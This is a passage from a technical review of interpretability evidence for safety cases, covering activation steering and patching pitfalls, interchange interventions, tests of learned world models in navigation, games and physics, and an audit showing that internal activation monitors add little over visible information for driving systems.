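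One explanation is that the vector recreates the state the model normally reaches when it translates. If so, copying the model's own activations from a correct prompt should also work, and so should the vector when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the prompts. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions. In the table, 0 is no effect and 1 is the effect of copying the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

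| Intervention at a single layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations from a correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions of the same large size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At its usual size, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, a vector of that size built for a different task worked at least as well as the one built for the tested task. Two directions based on the natural difference between correct and scrambled prompts also worked at least as well, while a random direction had a weaker effect. In Llama, only the vector built for the tested task worked, but it did not recreate the model's natural state at that layer. The study covers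 one task and one layer per model, which the researchers selected because steering worked well there. Still, it shows that successful steering does not by itself reveal what the model normally uses.

The same study describes an edit that did change a state the model computes with. The researchers trained Qwen to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state was a single bit whose value depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the bit in the activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random directions.

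The researchers also kept the edit the same and changed the next move. The model's answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had simply pushed the model towards one particular answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the state, because the rules of the task determine what should follow from the edited state, as the rules of Othello do for an edited board. However, the researchers had specifically trained this model to write down its state, and a general-purpose model may not keep any state in such a convenient form.

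### Patching that wakes a dormant pathway

Even a small and precise edit can activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens when researchers patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. If *v* is a direction of length 1, copying from run A into run B gives

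*h*′ = *h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*.

Suppose one component of the warehouse network holds two numbers, *x* and *y*. *x* is +1 if a person is ahead and −1 if the aisle is empty, but no later layer uses it. A large *y* makes the vehicle brake, but *y* becomes large only when there is smoke in the camera image. None of the recordings contain smoke, so *y* is 0 in all of them, and the component's activations are (1, 0) with a person and (−1, 0) without. Some other part of the network makes the vehicle brake for people.

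Now suppose the researchers choose *v* = (1, 1)/√2 and copy from a recording with a person into one of an empty aisle. The values of *v* · *h* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the difference is √2. The patched activations are

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Since *y* is now 1, the vehicle brakes in the empty aisle. The braking comes from *y*, while the two recordings differ only in *x*, which the network never connects to *y*. The researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that *v* carries the person's position and that the vehicle brakes because of it. Copying both numbers would reveal the mistake, because the activations would become (1, 0), *y* would stay at 0, and the vehicle would drive on.

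Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in a language model. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An automated search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to this task. The researchers found a similar problem when they patched facts about the world.

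Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that such a layer contains two genuine representations whose effects normally cancel out, because their results suggest that nearly every layer of this kind between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair. They also found a direction for the order of the names, which held up in further tests of the mechanism. This direction lay in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, where they argue that such illusions are less likely. Patching can therefore correctly identify a direction the model uses, but a change in the output is not enough to show that it has done so.

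### Components that fail to transfer

A component can be essential to a task and contain readable information about it without carrying the information researchers attribute to it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) searched three language models for attention heads (components that move information between words) that the models needed for particular kinds of problem. In Qwen, one head mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. A probe could read information about the task from the heads in its group. Restoring the head's original activations across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by ablating it.

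The head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the choice between addition and subtraction. If it carried that choice, copying its activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add. This copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the log-probability rose more, by 1.338, when Quirke copied the activations from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target.

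In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed this one. In the warehouse, a component that adjusts for the brightness of the image could give a similar result. Without it, the vehicle might fail to stop for people, even though the component does not represent where they are.

The models may still contain a transferable instruction despite these failures. Quirke's method recovered a known function vector when the prompt left the task open, raising the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.

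### Interchange interventions: a worked example

Most of the tests above show whether changing some activations changes the output. A stricter test checks whether the output changes exactly as a specific explanation predicts. Researchers write the explanation as a short algorithm and make matching changes to the algorithm and the network. In an interchange intervention, they run both on one input but replace an intermediate value in each with the value it would have had on another input.

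Suppose the warehouse network also receives the weight of the load, and researchers propose that it follows this rule:

brake if *D* ≤ *B*,

where *D* is the distance to the nearest person in the vehicle's path and *B* is the distance the vehicle needs to stop. *B* is 3 metres with a light load and 4 metres with a heavy one.

| Run | *D* | *B* | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, person 3.5 m ahead | 3.5 | 3 | Keep going |
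| Heavy load, person 6 m ahead | 6 | 4 | Keep going |
| Light-load run with *B* from the heavy-load run | 3.5 | 4 | Brake |
| Light-load run with *D* from the heavy-load run | 6 | 3 | Keep going |

The researchers identify the activations they think hold *B* and copy them from the heavy-load run into the light-load run. If the vehicle brakes, the network has behaved as the rule predicts. This is good evidence because the vehicle did not brake in either original run, so the copied activations cannot simply have contained a decision to brake.

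Swapping *D* is much less informative here, because the rule predicts that the vehicle will keep going, and it would also keep going if the researchers had copied activations that have no effect.

The researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Millière and Buckner explain that if the share is 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that preserves its causal structure. A lower score makes it an approximate abstraction. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires the match to hold for every input and every relevant intervention, so an experiment on a sample can support the claim but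 not prove it.

A high score can also be misleading if most swaps should leave the output unchanged. If the rule predicts braking after only 10 of 100 swaps, a network that never brakes scores 90%. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for swaps that should change the output. Shih and colleagues similarly scored their edits only on cases where the original and edited states lead to different answers.

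### When the mapping does all the work

In a real network, *D* and *B* may be spread across the same activations, instead of each having its own as in the example so far. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activations into separate parts for *D* and *B*. They swap the chosen part and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

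Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is almost meaningless without such a restriction. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models under standard training. Another is, roughly, that for every possible output, there are activations that would produce it.

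In the warehouse example, an unrestricted map could identify each recording from its activations and look up the correct *D* and *B* in a table. After the swap, the reverse map could compute whether the rule requires braking, then output any activations that make the network brake or keep going accordingly. The match would be perfect, even though all the reasoning about distances took place in the map and the network contributed only the ability to produce two outputs.

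Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments with a task that Makelov and colleagues had studied, in which the model must choose the right name. They applied flexible nonlinear maps to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%. They also aligned the smallest trained models in the same family with the algorithm, although those models could not do the task either.

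Allowing only linear maps avoids this form of the problem, but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly. There is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear maps are also not a complete safeguard, since the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found were linear.

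The dilemma seems less severe for a safety case than for a general theory of what networks compute. The developer can choose a class of maps before running the test and apply the same class to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores close to 100%, the result provides no evidence about what the network learned. If it scores near chance and the trained network scores 95%, training must have made the proposed variables easier to find. The complexity of the map is informative too, since Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. This comparison doesn't rule out that other algorithms match the network equally well.

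### Which tests support a claim of use, and for which inputs

No single test avoids all of these problems, but different tests have different weaknesses. The manufacturer of the warehouse vehicle could begin by replaying recordings in which the vehicle should stop, with the person's represented position removed from the activations. If the vehicle stops less often, and removing the same number of random directions makes little difference, the braking depends on something in the removed information. Supplying the position again should restore the braking.

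The manufacturer could then change the position instead of removing it. Moving the represented person from 6 metres away to 3.5 should make a heavily loaded vehicle brake but not a lightly loaded one. As in the flipped-bit experiment, the correct response to the edit depends on the situation, so an edit that merely triggers the brakes will fail the test. The change should be about as large as the natural difference between recordings of people at those two distances. Random changes of the same size, and patches from other recordings with a person at the original distance, should not have the same effect. Copying all of the component's activations from a recording with a person at the new distance should produce the same result as editing the position alone. If only the narrower edit works, it may have activated a dormant pathway.

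Together, these results would be strong evidence that the vehicle's braking depends on the represented position, but they would not rule out other influences. For example, the vehicle might also brake for any large dark shape, which could save a person whose position the network fails to represent.

Showing that a model does not use some information takes more evidence than showing that it does. Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the network can recognise a company uniform but does not use this information in braking. Removing or changing the information at any layer where a probe can find it should then have no effect on braking. Researchers should also try nonlinear methods and remove several copies at once. They need a positive control, such as showing that the same method changes braking when applied to a person's position. Even then, the result covers only forms of the information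 that their methods can reach.

Any claim that a model uses a representation also has to specify which inputs it covers. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries when a word is hidden but not when it is visible. In the flipped-bit experiment, results on one version of the task were weaker when the model wrote the earlier states itself than when the researchers supplied them. An average can hide such differences. Suppose edits to a person's represented position have the predicted effect in 950 of 1,000 warehouse recordings, including all 900 from the day shift. The edits then work in only 50 of the 100 night recordings. The overall success rate is 95%, but for half of the night recordings the manufacturer has no evidence that the vehicle brakes because of where it represents the person to be.

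## Does the represented world stay accurate when conditions change?

A network can represent its surroundings accurately in every recording researchers have made, but inaccurately when conditions change. The warehouse vehicle's safety case requires the represented position of a person to match the real one by day and at night, and with every load the vehicle may carry. Networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan show how misleading good results in familiar conditions can be.

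### A street map as states and transitions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on routes between the start and end points of New York taxi rides. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest", but no map.

The researchers described the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each state pairs the current intersection with a destination, which gives about 21 million states. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way.

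A common test of such a model is whether its most probable next move is legal. A model that identified the legal moves exactly after every possible route would have recovered the whole map, but one that is almost always right may have recovered very little. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

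### Compression and distinction

Longer sequences of moves can distinguish states that allow the same next moves. A driver at either of two neighbouring street corners may be able to go north or east, but the sequence "north, north, west" may be possible from only one of them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some sequence of moves distinguishes them.

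Let *L*(*q*) be the set of all sequences that are legal from state *q*, and let *L*ₘ(*s*) be the set of sequences that the model accepts after route *s*. In the main experiments, the model "accepts" a sequence if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A model with the right map satisfies

*L*ₘ(*s*) = *L*(*q*) for every route *s* that leads to *q*.

The compression test uses two routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. How the taxi got there doesn't affect where it can go next, so *L*ₘ(*s*₁) should equal *L*ₘ(*s*₂). The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after *s*₁. If the model rejected any of them after *s*₂, it failed for that pair.

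The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different states. The researchers listed the shortest sequences that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the sequences that the model separates in this way that are, on the map, legal from the first state but not from the second.

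### The Manhattan results

One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city. The last four columns of the table give the share of valid routes when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% |
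|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of start and destination pairs that were not in its training data. A linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases. But in about nine out of ten compression tests, the continuations it accepted depended on how the taxi had reached the intersection.

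Some of the low scores are weaker evidence of an inaccurate map than they seem. Training on shortest routes pushes the probability of legal but wasteful turns towards zero, so the model may give a turn a low probability because it is inefficient rather than because the model's map lacks the street. This could explain much of the poor distinction recall, but not the poor compression score, because the shortest way onward from an intersection is the same however the taxi got there. The 1% threshold also weakens the test, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a disagreement.

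The detour test supports the same conclusion without needing such a threshold. The shortest-route training examples averaged about 40 symbols, so with detours at 1% of turns, roughly a third of routes of that length would contain one. About a third of the model's routes failed, so a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route, even though a legal way to the destination always remained.

The random-walk model was far more robust. Even when the researchers replaced half of its turns, 97% of its routes were valid. Random walks, unlike shortest routes, contain wrong turns and recoveries from them. But the model's map was still faulty. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the streets that each model's directions implied, the random-walk model's map included streets that passed over others or ran east but were labelled "northwest". When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's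 own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

For these maps, the researchers drew starts and destinations evenly from the whole city, unlike in the training data. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. They also sampled each turn instead of always taking the most probable one, which may account for part of the drop.

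### Familiar games hide failures

Othello shows the same dependence on training data. Vafa and colleagues tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and still played legally in at least 96% of games with detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when 10% of its moves were replaced with random ones. Most of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents and uses the board comes from the version trained on random games, so a reviewer could not assume that the same design trained on expert play had learned to represent the board equally well.

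Chess models that almost always play legal moves in ordinary games can still make illegal ones when an opponent tries to provoke them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models. Those with the largest training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then attacked the models by always playing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model made an illegal move in at least one attack.

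One of the most robust models was trained on 16 million human games. After familiar openings, the strongest attack succeeded against it in just under 40% of games. When each player began with 30 random moves, the attack succeeded in 86%. Even an opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal reply in 50% of these games, compared with 11% after familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good play lead games towards familiar positions, where their errors are rare. Many of the models also became suddenly unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

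The study also bears on whether a probe would have given warning. In one attack, the researchers chose moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. For the models with the largest training sets, at least 80% of the illegal moves this provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the probe's board was accurate enough to rule those moves out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they could read had little influence on most models' moves. However, they probed only the last layer, and Hazineh and colleagues had found that Othello-GPT stops using the board before that point. A copy of the board in an earlier layer may have had more influence.

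### What a model learns from further training

Tests based on legal moves and detours evaluate a finished model. When developers train a model further, for a new task or version, it also matters how the model generalises from the new data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Despite its name, the probe does not read activations.

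For Othello, the researchers made 100 small datasets. In each, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always shared a label. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and examined its predictions for other lists of moves. Let *m*(*x*) be a copy's prediction for a list of moves *x*, and *b*(*x*) the resulting board. Before rescaling, the two scores are

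respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given *b*(*x*) = *b*(*x*′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given *b*(*x*) ≠ *b*(*x*′)).

On the rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not made the network more likely to generalise by board. The trained network was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves, which suggests that it had learned only enough about the board to find those moves.

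The earlier training still helped. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to report which colour had more discs, the network already trained to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. But their results limit what the editing experiments on Othello-GPT can support, because a model may use its internal representation of the board to choose moves, yet rely on something else to generalise when it learns a new task.

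### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The same study applied the idea to physics. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions, including in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

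*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of planet and sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

To see what law the model had learned, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The model's predictions probably followed no consistent law, so the search fitted a different formula to each sample. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the data were good enough for the task.

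*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't show which intervals were next to each other, so the model had to learn this during training, and it only partly did. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

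What their model then learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. They did not intervene on the activations, so the probe results are better evidence of what information each model contained than of what it used.

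The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. A developer choosing between the two models on accuracy alone would pick it. But if another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and continuing the old curve would give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the forces would work in such unfamiliar situations.

### From small models to large ones

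Most of these networks had fewer than two billion parameters and learned from a single kind of sequence. Current large models have trained on descriptions of maps, chess and physics, can reason at length before answering, and can often run a program to keep track of a situation. Their error rates cannot be inferred from those of a small network trained on taxi routes. The reasoning behind the tests still applies, because a network of any size can produce legal next steps and yield an accurate probe even if its map is faulty.

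Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the large models of the time. In 2024, GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about how three people were seated, but it scored 0.21 on compression because, when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often judged a new statement differently depending on which set it was given. In 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly at inferring gravitational forces from 10 examples per solar system, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

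Stronger models do much better in later tests but show some of the same sensitivity to conditions. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells and a list of events, such as reflecting a region or moving an object until it hits an obstacle, and asked them to write out the final grid without using tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one event and 13% after 64. A constant success rate of 97% per event would produce roughly this decline, since 0.97⁶⁴ is about 0.14. After 16 events, most of the model's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells. An agent that acts for hours without checking its surroundings could accumulate errors in the same way.

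Models also still struggle more in unfamiliar situations. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 chose an illegal move in 33.8% of positions, compared with 74.7% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 did so most often in the positions least like its training data. It was using its lowest reasoning setting, so the result is little evidence of how it performs when it can reason for longer.

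An accurate account of a situation does not guarantee the right action either. *EnigmaForge* (2026) hides the facts of an invented world, and a problem to solve, in a story. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.919 out of 1 for reconstructing the facts, the second-best result. Without being told the problem, it succeeded in only 22.0% of cases, compared with 80.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Success required getting every fact right as well as choosing the right action, so some of these failures may come from a single missing fact.

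*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question a safety case has to answer, because it changed the conditions and kept everything else the same. Its models explored a detailed simulation of Hong Kong, answered questions about their surroundings and walked to nearby destinations. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Questions, clear day | Dusk | Night | Rain | Short walks, clear day | Short walks, night |
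|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 55.5 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.1 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 48.8 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered questions almost equally well on a clear day, but at dusk Opus 5's score fell 12.7 percentage points and Gemini's fell 4.5. All four models did worse at dusk than at night, so tests run only at noon and midnight would have missed the worst case.

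Ju and colleagues also closed a street after the model had set off, told the model and marked the closure on the map. The 12 models tested respected the closure in only 10% to 47% of attempts. Hardly any reached the destination, but few managed long walks without a closure either, so the closure may not have been the reason. These four studies from 2026 measured only behaviour, so they cannot show whether a failure began with a wrong representation or with a correct one that the model did not use.

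### Predicting the world and assuring safety

In June 2026, Zou, a safety researcher at the University of York, distinguished between two things people may expect from a world model, prediction and assurance. Prediction estimates how the world is likely to develop. Assurance must justify confidence that the system stays acceptably safe when sensors degrade, visibility drops or an assumption fails. A model can be excellent at prediction and still be wrong about whether the system is acceptably safe under those conditions.

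Suppose the warehouse is bright and busy by day, and dim and almost empty at night. In 1,000 daytime hours the vehicle meets people 10,000 times and has 10 near misses, or one per 1,000 encounters. In 1,000 night hours it meets people 500 times and has two near misses, or four per 1,000 encounters. A model trained on these records will correctly predict fewer near misses in a dim hour than in a bright one. Now suppose half the lamps fail on a busy afternoon. If poor light makes each encounter riskier, the rate rises to four per 1,000 encounters. With the usual daytime traffic, that is 40 near misses per 1,000 hours instead of 10, even though the records associate dim light with fewer near misses.

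Judea Pearl, whose work on causation Zou draws on, writes the two quantities as

P(near miss | dim) and P(near miss | do(dim)).

Records of hours that happened to be dim are not enough to establish what would happen if something dimmed the light, because night workers might also be more tired. To find out, the manufacturer would have to dim the lamps during a controlled trial.

Dimming the lamps, smearing the lens or dropping camera frames tests whether the network still represents a person's position accurately. Editing that position in the network's activations shows only how the network uses it. A network could do well in the editing experiments and still place everyone a metre too far away at dusk, then use that wrong distance when it brakes.

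### Evidence about the operating conditions

A safety case that relies on a represented state should therefore report the probe's accuracy and the effect of interventions separately for each operating condition. It should also cover combinations of conditions, and three levels of light, two loads, four postures and a clean or dirty lens make 48 of them. If the vehicle passes 300 independent trials in one combination without a failure, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Doing this for all 48 would take 14,400 trials. The manufacturer will probably group some combinations for testing and then have to argue that they are alike in the ways that matter.

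Testing only the extremes of a range can miss failures in the middle, as the results at dusk suggest. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar dip in a small network that learned from random walks on a grid. The network predicted a legal next step with 100% accuracy after two or three steps, 71% after about 11 and more than 96% beyond 30. It seems to have relied on reversing its last move early in a walk and on a map of the grid later, with the dip in between.

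Engineers can adapt compression and distinction tests to the vehicle. For compression, they would bring it to the same spot by two routes, with the same person ahead, and check that it brakes at the same point. For distinction, they would compare an empty aisle with one where a worker has just stepped behind a shelf. The two camera images may be identical at that moment, but the vehicle should approach the second aisle more slowly. Engineers should also search for failures deliberately, as Balogh and Jelasity did, because random trials may rarely produce the worst sequence of events.

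Some conditions will change after the vehicle enters service. Zou argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold, and work out what follows if they do not. For the warehouse, this could mean using a light sensor to lower the speed limit when the aisle becomes darker than in any trial. The parts of the system must also use the same definition of dark. Zou warns that perception software, simulators, runtime monitors and the safety case may each use a different definition of the limits of safe operation.

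### After a model update

Evidence about a representation applies to the version of the model in which researchers found it. In the Hong Kong simulation, Claude Opus 5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 in every condition, but its success rate on short daytime walks was 26 percentage points lower. A developer who relied on the question results would have wrongly expected the new version to do better on those walks too.

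Further training can also change a model's representation without changing how the model works. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid after seeing a tour of all its squares. On a larger grid, it found only 3.6% of straight paths from one edge to the opposite edge. After further training with random walks, it found 78% of them, and its activations looked more like a map of the grid.

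The researchers then erased the activations for all past direction words at the input to each layer in turn. The network trained only on random walks no longer needed those words from the eighth of its 12 layers onwards, which indicates that it had built a map it could use without them. The updated shortest-path network still depended on them in every layer, as it had before the update. A manufacturer that looked only at the activations could have concluded that the update had replaced a fragile method with a proper map.

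After an update, the manufacturer can reuse its labelled recordings, list of conditions and experiment designs, but it has to measure the results again. It should run the old probe and also train a new one. If only the old probe fails, the network may have stored the same information in a different form. A runtime alarm that still used the old probe would then stop working, even if the vehicle braked as well as before. If both probes work, the manufacturer still has to repeat the interventions, because the new version's braking may no longer depend on the position the probes read.

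## Do internal findings add anything to tests of behaviour?

Suppose the warehouse manufacturer has shown that its network represents people accurately and brakes because of those representations, at dusk as well as at noon. A reviewer who already has the results of ten thousand staged encounters can still ask what this adds. The incremental value of evidence is what it contributes beyond the other available evidence. This value can be close to zero even when the evidence is accurate and looks impressive on its own.

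### An audit of two driving systems

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, directly measured how much internal findings add to tests of behaviour. They studied monitors that warn when either of two driving systems is likely to be wrong. LaneSegNet maps the nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans a car's route for the next three seconds.

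For each system, they asked whether errors are more common when the activations differ from those in training, and whether a probe trained on labelled failures can predict new ones. They then asked whether adding the activations improves a monitor that already has the information visible from outside the system.

The monitors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. Unusual activations predicted bad maps fairly well, with an AUROC of up to 0.729, but were little or no better than guessing for the planner (0.500 and 0.526). Trained probes did better, reaching 0.780 for the maps and 0.868 for the planned routes. Taken alone, these results could have led a team to report that internal monitoring works.

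Advani and colleagues then built monitors that didn't use activations. For LaneSegNet, they computed 167 numbers from its output map, such as the model's confidence in each lane and how sharply the lanes curved. For VAD, they used 24 numbers describing the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned route.

| System and type of failure | Activations only | Visible information only | Both |
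|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: route more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m too far to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: touches the road boundary when the human driver did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
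| VAD: passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding the activations never produced an improvement distinguishable from chance. For LaneSegNet, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008). When the researchers retrained the monitors five times, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely for monitors of this kind.

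With the riskiest 20% of maps rejected, blending the scores of the two LaneSegNet monitors lowered the failure rate among the rest from 32.86% with the visible monitor alone to 32.78%.

Extra information can make a monitor worse, because a monitor trained on limited data may not learn to ignore what is unhelpful. VAD's planning activations add 512 numbers to the original 24, which gives the monitor many more chances to learn accidental patterns. The results therefore show only that these monitors could not extract anything helpful from the activations, which may still contain new information.

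A different baseline could easily have reversed the conclusion. On a combined measure of route errors and collisions, the activations scored 0.844. This was higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned route and command (0.815), but lower than all the visible information together (0.900). A developer who compared a probe with only one of the weaker baselines would have found an advantage that disappears when all the visible information is used.

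### Failures that the planned route does not reveal

An obvious objection to most of the VAD results is that the visible monitor might do well simply by learning which routes look unlike human driving. The researchers defined several of the failures by comparing VAD's route with a human driver's. The visible monitor receives VAD's route, so it already has half of the comparison.

Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two failures in the table. Whether a route touches the road boundary depends on the map, and whether it passes too close to someone depends on where other people and vehicles will be. The visible monitor received neither the map nor these future positions. If VAD's activations contained useful information about the surroundings that its route did not reflect, that information should have helped with these two failures.

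It did not help with the boundary. For close passes, the main comparison was between separate monitors, and their scores were almost identical. Another monitor, which read VAD's representations of the 32 road users VAD had detected most confidently, scored 0.697.

Comparing monitors separately is a weaker test than combining them, as Advani and colleagues point out. Suppose one monitor catches 90 of 100 failures in the warehouse and another catches 85. If 84 of the 85 are among the 90, the two together catch 91. If the second monitor catches 8 of the 10 failures the first missed, they catch 98. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so only testing the monitors together shows whether the second is worth having. The comparison must also hold the number of false alarms fixed, since two monitors will usually raise more alarms than one.

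The heading results can mislead for a different reason. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795. Within sharp turns, where most of the errors occurred, every monitor scored close to chance. The high scores came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving, which doesn't require a probe.

The audit covers two systems and fairly simple monitors. VAD never drove the routes it planned, so touching a boundary on the map only approximates an accident. Earlier work found that a car's own motion is unusually informative on the dataset used for VAD, which may have made the visible baseline harder to beat than elsewhere. Even so, the audit is strong evidence that a probe's success at predicting failures does not show that looking inside the system was necessary.

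### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

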